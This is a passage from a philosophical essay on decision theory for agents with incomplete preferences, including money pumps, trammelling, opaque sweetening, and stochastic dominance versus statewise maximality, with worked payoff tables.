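The critics' remaining objection is that an agent following these rules ends up looking like an expected utility maximiser. Under certainty, this is true of any single run in the sense that the outcome ranks first in some completion of the agent's preferences. For example, an agent that ends with B in the simple pump looks as if it ranked B first, A+ second and A third. In general, the agent doesn't prefer any available outcome to a permitted one, so a completion can rank the permitted outcome first without reversing any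 of the agent's preferences.

A completion, however, need not rank options by expected utility. When the options are A, B and C, a completion can rank the sure payment C first, although no expected utility maximiser would choose it.

Longer sequences of choices don't change this. In the comments on his post, Petersen described an agent that takes either A or B+ and then also takes either A+ or B. With the payoffs from the rain example, the agent has four plans.

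| Plan | If it rains | If it is dry | Best if the probability of rain is |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, then A+ | 20.5 | 0.5 | 0.525 or more |
| A, then B | 10 | 10 | never |
| B+, then A+ | 11 | 11 | 0.475 to 0.525 |
| B+, then B | 0.5 | 20.5 | 0.475 or less |

Maximality excludes only the second plan, and each of the others is one that some maximiser would follow. But no maximiser with a fixed probability would follow the first plan on one occasion and the last on another. If we represented the agent as indifferent between A and B+, which fixes the probability at 0.525, we would wrongly predict that the agent never takes B+ and then B.

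Petersen makes the same point with separate menus. Suppose the agent takes B from a menu of A, A+ and B, and A+ from a menu of A+, B and B+. The first choice requires a probability of at most 0.475 and the second a probability of at least 0.5, so no single probability fits both. An agent with gaps can make both choices, and we can correctly predict that it will avoid A on the first menu and B on the second. The only complete ranking that permits both A+ and B on the first menu treats them as equal, so we would wrongly predict that the agent takes B+ on the second.

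Thornley proposed a test that uses a single series of offers. An observer already knows that the agent prefers A plus a dollar to A alone. The agent chooses A over B, then swaps A for B, and then refuses to swap B for A plus a dollar. If it had been indifferent between A and B, it would have accepted the last swap. The Caprice Rule permits all three choices, so an agent that follows it can still reveal the gap. But the test only works if the agent doesn't expect the later offers. Otherwise, an agent that ranks B first might choose A only because it knows it can swap A for B later.

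He also stated that the Caprice Rule would make preferences complete for practical purposes once the agent had turned down, for every pair of options with a gap between them, something it prefers to one of the two. This can never happen if the only options are A, A+, B and B+, because the agent prefers none of them to A+ or B+.

Such tests are harder for someone who can't choose the menus. In *Are People Maximizing an Incomplete Preference?*, Ribeiro and Cajueiro (2025) show that checking whether a given set of observed choices fits the maximisation of a preference becomes computationally hard once the preference need not be complete.

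### Whether the agent completes its preferences at the start

Petersen and Eric Chen, who co-wrote part of the post, give a conceptual argument, not a theorem, that no trammelling occurs when the agent knows the structure of its decision tree. They compare the agent to a mule that stands five metres from both hay and water and can't compare the two. Once the mule starts walking towards the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but it chose that direction arbitrarily, and we wanted only that the choice be arbitrary. The agent likewise picks arbitrarily among several permissible plans and then carries out the one it picked.

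Wentworth was not satisfied. As he understood the rule, the agent somehow picks one of the plans that are permissible, "whatever that means", and from then on behaves as though its preferences were complete, even though we may not know beforehand which completion it will settle on. He thought Petersen had moved all the trammelling to the start and then defined "trammelling" so that this no longer counted.

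Petersen calls an option permissible if it is in the choice set. By trammelling he means that this set shrinks as the agent makes repeated choices, whichever option it takes. When Wentworth asked what preferences the agent's behaviour would reveal, Petersen replied that inferring a preference from one choice may lead us to mispredict the next choice from a new menu.

Petersen's rule lets an agent change plans, whereas Wentworth's picture fits an agent that adopts one plan and sticks to it. As long as the agent can still reach both A+ and B, it may set out for one and then switch to the other, because both plans remain permissible. The rule forbids only plans that are worse than something the agent could have had. Petersen is therefore right that the agent doesn't complete its preferences at the start, although any single run will look as if it had.

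Another commenter pointed out that the rule does override a gap in one sense. Suppose the agent chooses between A and B, and knows that it can later swap B for A+. It must take B, since taking A would forgo a sure half unit, so it reliably takes B even though A and B are unranked. Petersen answered that the agent may still end with either A+ or B, and that neither is mandatory. Both descriptions are correct, because the gap between the final outcomes remains but the agent's first step is no longer arbitrary. An observer who saw only that step would think that the agent preferred B to A.

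Another commenter accepted that incomplete preferences help us predict an agent but doubted that they help us build one. If some complete ranking can always explain what the agent did, the commenter argued, we could build an agent with that ranking and without preferential gaps. This is a good argument if the agent will make only one decision. But if it will face many separate menus, no single ranking produces all its choices, so the designer would have to know in advance which ranking to install for each menu.

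The designer could try to get round this by building an agent that draws a new probability between 0.4 and 0.6 for each menu and maximises expected utility with it. That agent could take B from the first of Petersen's menus and A+ from the second. But like any maximiser whose estimate drifts, it would never take the sure payment C when A and B are available. And whenever it drew 0.6 while holding B, it would pay up to 2 units to swap B for A. Maximality permits such payments without requiring them, so a designer can add a rule against paying without making the agent act against its preferences.

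## Whether gaps survive when future choices are foreseen

Drawing a new probability for each menu is a poor policy for an agent that knows in advance which menus may come up. In the critic's two-step game, where a menu is selected at random and the agent then chooses from it, the agent can compare whole plans before the menu is selected.

Suppose a fair coin toss determines the agent's options. On heads the agent chooses between A+ and B, and on tails between A and B. Let p be the probability of rain, and let "A+/B" stand for the plan of taking A+ on heads and B on tails.

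| Plan | Taken on heads | Taken on tails | Expected utility | Best if p is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A+/A | A+ | A | 10p + 0.25 | 0.5 to 0.6 |
| A+/B | A+ | B | 5.25 | 0.475 to 0.5 |
| B/B | B | B | 10 − 10p | 0.4 to 0.475 |
| B/A | B | A | 5 | never |

Choosing B/A would reveal a gap, but an agent that applies maximality to plans rules it out because A+/B is better at every probability. The agent still has gaps between the other three plans. The difference between A+/A and B/B is 20p − 9.75, which ranges from −1.75 to 2.25, so this gap is as wide as the original one between A and B.

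A+/B offers better chances than B/A whether or not it rains, so the case against B/A doesn't require a probability of rain. If it rains, A+/B yields 10.5 or 0 with equal chances, and B/A yields 10 or 0. If it is dry, A+/B yields 10 or 0.5, and B/A again yields 10 or 0.

### Two opaque boxes

Matters are less clear when the gap comes from the agent's values. Let A be the Fabergé egg, A+ the egg with ten dollars inside, and B the wedding album. The owner can't rank the album against the egg, with or without the money. Plan A+/B yields the egg with the money on heads and the album on tails, while plan B/A yields the album on heads and the egg alone on tails. However the coin lands, the owner has no preference between the two results. Yet both plans give an even chance of the egg or the album, and the egg comes with ten dollars only under A+/B.

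Caspar Hare's *Take the sugar* (2010) introduced a puzzle with this structure, now known as opaque sweetening. Someone tosses a coin to decide which of two opaque boxes will hold A and which will hold B, then adds a dollar to the right-hand box. You can't rank A and B, even with a dollar added to one of them. The puzzle is whether you must take the right-hand box. The only difference from the game is that Hare's dollar improves whichever item is in the right-hand box, whereas in the game only the egg can come with ten dollars.

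Francis and Gustafsson (2025), in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, state the two principles that conflict here.

- Stochastic dominance: the agent must prefer G to H if, for every possible outcome X, G is at least as likely as H to yield something at least as preferred as X, and for some X it is more likely.
- Statewise maximality: the agent need not prefer G to H if it may lack, in every state, a preference for G's outcome over H's.

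The two plans are equally likely to yield something at least as good as the egg alone, and the same is true of the album. Only A+/B can yield the egg with ten dollars. Stochastic dominance therefore requires the owner to prefer A+/B, but statewise maximality allows the owner to follow B/A.

Hare saw good arguments on both sides. If you could look inside the boxes, you would be content with either, so it seems that you may be content with either now. But the dollar is a reason to take the right-hand box, and you know of no reason to take the left. Hare also imagined a single box that contains either A or B, depending on a coin toss, which you can take with or without an extra dollar. In that case you obviously have to take the dollar, and the chances of each outcome are the same as with two boxes.

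He leaned towards a rule he called prospectism, which permits an option if and only if it has the highest expected utility on some completion of the agent's preferences. This is E-admissibility with completions in place of probabilities. Prospectism forbids B/A because A+/B has higher expected utility on every completion, by half the value of ten dollars.

### No worse in any state

Bales, Cohen and Handfield (2013), in *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences*, reject prospectism because it conflicts with a principle they call Competitiveness. According to this principle, an action that doesn't affect which state obtains is permissible if, in every state, its outcome is no worse than that of any alternative. They present it as a modest extension of dominance reasoning. Suppose one option yields A+ in both of two states, and another yields A in one state and B in the other.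 Ordinary dominance doesn't settle the choice, because the agent can't rank A+ against B, but the first option seems plainly required. Bales and colleagues' explanation is that it is sometimes better and never worse.

They therefore treat Hare's two cases differently. With a single box, adding the dollar improves the outcome whatever the box contains. With two boxes, the agent never prefers the contents of the right-hand box to those of the left.

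To show that one can't simply list the dollar as a reason, they describe someone who has lost everything in a fire. A charity tossed a coin to decide which of two boxes would get a voucher for a suit shop and which would get a voucher for a casual clothes shop. It also added a dollar to the right-hand box and, if the coin landed heads, a suit to both boxes.

| Box | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Right | suit voucher, suit, dollar | casual voucher, dollar |
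| Left | casual voucher, suit | suit voucher |

The person can't rank most of the combinations, but much prefers a suit together with casual clothes to anything with a suit voucher. They should take the left-hand box. But both boxes offer the same chance of each voucher and of the suit, and only the right-hand box has a dollar, so Hare's way of listing reasons favours the wrong box.

This is a good objection to counting the parts of an outcome separately, but it doesn't apply to stochastic dominance, which compares whole outcomes. The left-hand box offers an even chance of the best combination and the right-hand box offers no chance of it, so stochastic dominance doesn't favour the right-hand box.

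Bales and colleagues also object that prospectism's verdict depends on exactly even odds. Suppose A goes into the right-hand box if a die lands six, and B goes there otherwise. Prospectism then permits taking either box, although the dollar is still in the right-hand one. In the single-box case, taking the dollar is compulsory at any odds. They find this mismatch surprising, but it arises because someone who takes the left-hand box gives up the dollar to raise the chance of A from one in six to five in six, which is a good exchange on some completions. At even odds, both boxes offer the same chance of A, so giving up the dollar gains nothing.

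In the two-step game, B/A is still worse than another plan when the odds are known but unequal. If heads has a probability of 1/6, B/A yields B with probability 1/6 and A with probability 5/6. Suppose the agent instead always takes A+ on heads, and on tails takes B one time in five and A otherwise. It still gets B with probability 1/6, but it gets A+ with probability 1/6 and A with probability 2/3.

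Schoenfield (2014), in *Decision Making in the Face of Parity*, defends a similar principle by appealing to the purpose of decision theory. In her example, a donor is carrying cash for one of two charities, a meals programme and an arts programme, which are on a par. One is to the east and the other to the west, but the donor has forgotten which. A traveller with a heavy suitcase is walking east and could use a lift. Every value function in the set gives driving east the higher expected value, so the usual rules for such sets require it. Schoenfield thinks the donor may drive west, because the donor is certain that neither direction will produce more value than the other.

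She argues that expected value matters only as a means to getting what is actually valuable. If eating spinach certainly won't make you healthier than eating kale, a doctor who insists on spinach is no longer just looking after your health. She accuses theories that require driving east of an "expected-value fetish". She also replies that whether every reason to go west is also a reason to go east depends on how one describes the reasons. Helping one charity or the other is a reason to go in either direction, but helping whichever charity is in the west is a reason only to go west.

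Schoenfield adds that people who represent beliefs by a set of probabilities must also find another decision theory, but this doesn't follow for the weather bets. In every combination of coin and weather, one of the two plans, A+/B and B/A, pays more than the other, and the agent prefers the larger payoff. One plan is therefore certain to turn out better, so her principle doesn't apply. The conflict she describes arises only if the agent has several value functions. When a gap comes entirely from beliefs, neither her argument nor Competitiveness permits the agent to follow B/A.

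### Better chances of the same things

The principle that you may adopt the attitude you would have with full information is questionable. Francis and Gustafsson consider a gamble that yields A+ on heads and A on tails, and another that does the reverse. You are certain not to be indifferent between them once you know how the coin landed, but you should be indifferent beforehand. Similarly, someone who can bet on heads, bet on tails or not bet knows that, with full information, one of the bets would look better than not betting, but it doesn't follow that betting is reasonable now. A defender of the argument has to explain why you may adopt the lack of preference you would have with full information, but not these other attitudes.

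Francis and Gustafsson also answer the charge that stochastic dominance ignores what the agent cares about. Suppose law pays better than poetry, but poetry is more fulfilling, and you can't rank the two careers. One gamble makes you a lawyer on heads and a poet on tails. The other makes you a poet on heads and a lawyer on tails, with an extra dollar of salary either way. The gambles offer equal prospects of fulfilment, and the second offers a dollar more in pay. Preferring the second gamble therefore rests on money and fulfilment, which are what you care about in the careers themselves. Francis and Gustafsson think the opposing view is the fetishistic one, because it depends on whether one outcome is preferred overall and neglects the considerations behind that preference.

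Their main argument starts from cases with no incomparability. An agent is coin-flip indifferent between two things if it doesn't mind which of them comes with heads and which with tails. Poison is worse than both an apple and an orange in every respect the agent cares about, so the agent should be coin-flip indifferent between poison and either fruit. The argument then uses four gambles over three equally likely states.

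| Gamble | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| G1 | apple | orange | poison |
| G2 | poison | orange | apple |
| G3 | orange | poison | apple |
| G4 | orange | apple | poison |

Each gamble differs from the one above it only in that it swaps poison and a piece of fruit between two states. By the sure-thing principle, the agent can ignore a state in which two gambles yield the same thing, so it should be indifferent between each gamble and the next. By transitivity, it should also be indifferent between G1 and G4. These yield the same thing in state 3, and ignoring that state leaves only a swap of the apple and the orange. The agent should therefore be coin-flip indifferent between the apple and the orange, even if it can't rank them.

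In the game, this means the owner doesn't mind whether the album comes with heads and the egg with tails, as in B/A, or the other way round. A+/B is ten dollars better than the reversed arrangement on heads and identical to it on tails. By transitivity, the owner must prefer A+/B to B/A. The game doesn't offer the reversed arrangement, but the argument needs only the owner's attitude to it.

One might object that assuming coin-flip indifference about poison already amounts to assuming most of stochastic dominance. Francis and Gustafsson reply that this assumption applies only to outcomes the agent can fully compare, and that anyone who denies it must give up nearly all reasoning based on probabilities. That seems right. Transitivity is easier to resist, and they concede that it may be less compelling for agents with preferential gaps. Someone who requires only Suzumura consistency, as Richard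 Bradley does, need not draw a conclusion about G1 and G4 from the three steps between them.

*Of marbles and matchsticks* (Lederman 2023) gives an argument that relies less on such chains. In the example, Mira collects marbles and matchsticks. She values each extra marble as much as the last, and the same goes for matchsticks. She is also risk-neutral. But she has no preference about whether to trade two marbles for four matchsticks, or two matchsticks for four marbles. She can play one of two games.

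| Game | Heads | Tails | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matchsticks | loses 4 matchsticks | gains 4 matchsticks | no change |
| Marbles | loses 2 marbles | gains 4 marbles | gains 1 marble |

Each game involves only one good, so Mira can value it by its average, and she should prefer the game with marbles. But on heads, the games differ by four matchsticks against two marbles, which she can't rank. On tails, they differ by four marbles against four matchsticks, and she plausibly doesn't prefer either. So the state-by-state principle permits her to play for matchsticks.

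Its defenders could deny that Mira should value even these simple games by their averages. Hare developed a theory of this kind, deferentialism, before he came to prefer prospectism. Deferentialism lets Mira leave ten dollars behind, but it has a serious drawback. Lederman shows that it also lets her turn down a coin toss that wins her a hundred matchsticks on heads and loses her one on tails. She can use a different completion in each state, so matchsticks may count for very little on heads and a great deal on tails.

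Lederman replies to Schoenfield's charge by citing Ralf Bader's *Stochastic dominance and opaque sweetening* (2017), which argues for using stochastic dominance even when some outcomes are incomparable. If stochastic dominance alone forbids the worse plan, one can reject that plan without caring about expected value for its own sake.

Stochastic dominance also has an awkward consequence. Suppose the gap between A and B survives any improvement of less than 2 units, and there are five equally likely states.

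| Gamble | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | State 4 | State 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | A with 0.1 | A with 0.6 | A with 1.1 | A with 1.6 | B with 0.1 |
| Y | A with 0.5 | A with 1 | A with 1.5 | B | A |

X is worse than Y in the first three states, and the agent can't rank them in the other two. But for each outcome Y might yield, X is equally likely to yield that outcome plus 0.1, so stochastic dominance requires the agent to choose X. Lederman reports Ryan Doody's argument that believers in incomplete preferences have to accept such verdicts, even though the required option is never better and probably worse. In *Hard Choices Made Harder*, Doody develops a wider result, that no decision theory for agents with gaps can satisfy a handful of plausible constraints together.

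Y wins in more states, but choosing by counting wins leads to trouble. Francis and Gustafsson describe three gambles, each of which yields A+, A and B in a different order across three states.

| Gamble | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | A+ | B | A |
| Second | A | A+ | B |
| Third | B | A | A+ |

The first gamble is better than the second in state 1, and the agent can't rank them in the other states. The second compares to the third in the same way, and the third to the first. An agent that prefers any gamble that is better in some states and worse in none will therefore have circular preferences. Accepting X seems the smaller of the two drawbacks, since its chances are better.

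### What foresight leaves of a gap

If stochastic dominance is right, an agent that foresees the game never follows B/A, whether its gap comes from beliefs or from values. An observer can therefore rule out B/A, but is still uncertain which of the other three plans the agent will take. Each of those three fits some complete ranking.

Playing the game repeatedly doesn't necessarily help the observer. Suppose the agent plays two rounds on the same day's weather and follows A+/A in one and B/B in the other. No maximiser with a fixed probability would do this. But the two rounds are together worth 10.25, while following A+/B twice is worth 10.5, so an agent that foresees both rounds won't mix its plans like this either. If the rounds depend on different days' weather, the agent may well mix them, but so might a maximiser with a different probability for each day.

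Mira's case shows that a gap might still appear in a single foreseen choice. Suppose she is offered a coin toss that will either give her four matchsticks and cost her two marbles, or give her four marbles and cost her two matchsticks. On average she gains one of each, so every fixed rate of exchange between marbles and matchsticks favours playing. But she doesn't prefer either result to what she has. Lederman considers Negative Dominance, the principle that an agent that cares about gambles only for their prizes shouldn't prefer one gamble to another unless it prefers some prize of the first to some prize of the second. If that principle is right, Mira may decline the toss, whereas a risk-neutral maximiser who values each good at a constant rate would play.

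Negative Dominance doesn't bring back B/A, because A+/B has a prize, A+, that the owner prefers to one of the prizes of B/A. Lederman proves that Negative Dominance is compatible with stochastic dominance, but it conflicts with the independence axiom once Mira values single-good games by their averages. He leaves open which to give up. Francis and Gustafsson reject Negative Dominance. They compare a job that pays $160,000 with 35 days of holiday to an even chance of $100,000 with 55 days or $200,000 with 5 days. The job offers more pay and more holiday than the gamble does on average, so someone who values both steadily would presumably prefer it, even without preferring it to either package in the gamble. This verdict seems more natural to me, and it rules out Mira's way of showing her gap.

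If statewise maximality is right instead, B/A remains permissible, but the agent accepts worse chances by following it. Over a hundred rounds with Hare-like prizes, it would end up with about fifty eggs and fifty albums, when it could have expected the same collection plus about $500.

Even the permission to follow B/A may be lost if the owner foresees two rounds and cares only about the final collection. If the coin lands once on each side, B/A yields an egg and an album, while A+/B yields an egg, an album and ten dollars. The owner prefers the second collection, so B/A now does worse in some states, and statewise maximality no longer guarantees that it is permissible. Bales and colleagues also mention a stronger version of their principle, which requires a competitive action whenever one is available. Following A+/B twice is competitive here but following B/A twice isn't, so the stronger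 version forbids following B/A twice.

The pattern is therefore safest in a game the agent plays only once. But the coin then lands only once, so the observer sees only one of the two choices, B over A+ or A over B. To see the whole plan, the observer would have to ask the agent for it before the toss.

### Menus the agent did not foresee

An agent that doesn't expect the second menu has no plan that covers both menus. It may take B when the alternative is A+, and later take A when the alternative is B, without rejecting a better plan it knew about. Both sides of the dispute can permit this, since stochastic dominance compares only the gambles the agent is considering. Petersen likewise blamed the missed gain in such cases on the agent's ignorance rather than its rule. The gap can then show in the agent's behaviour, as the tests with separate menus assumed.

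Between full foresight and complete surprise, much depends on how well the agent knows the odds of the menus. Let q be the chance of getting the menu with A+, and suppose that it has nothing to do with the weather. The advantage of A+/B over B/A is then

(2q − 1)(20p − 10) + 0.5q.

This is positive for every p from 0.4 to 0.6 only if q lies between 4/9 and 4/7, or roughly 0.44 and 0.57. An agent that knows q is in that interval has enough foresight to reject B/A.

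If the agent knows q is higher or lower than this, it can still improve on B/A by changing its choices on the two menus at different rates, as in the example with a one-in-six chance. But it must set those rates in advance, and a single pair of rates works only if the odds between the menus could vary by a factor of less than 5/3. If q might be anything from 0.3 to 0.7, the odds could vary by a factor of more than five. No plan is then better than B/A on every combination of p and q, so maximality permits B/A again.

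An experimenter who wants to see the pattern should therefore not tell the agent how often each menu will come up. This works only for a while, because an agent that meets the same menus often enough will learn how often each one appears.
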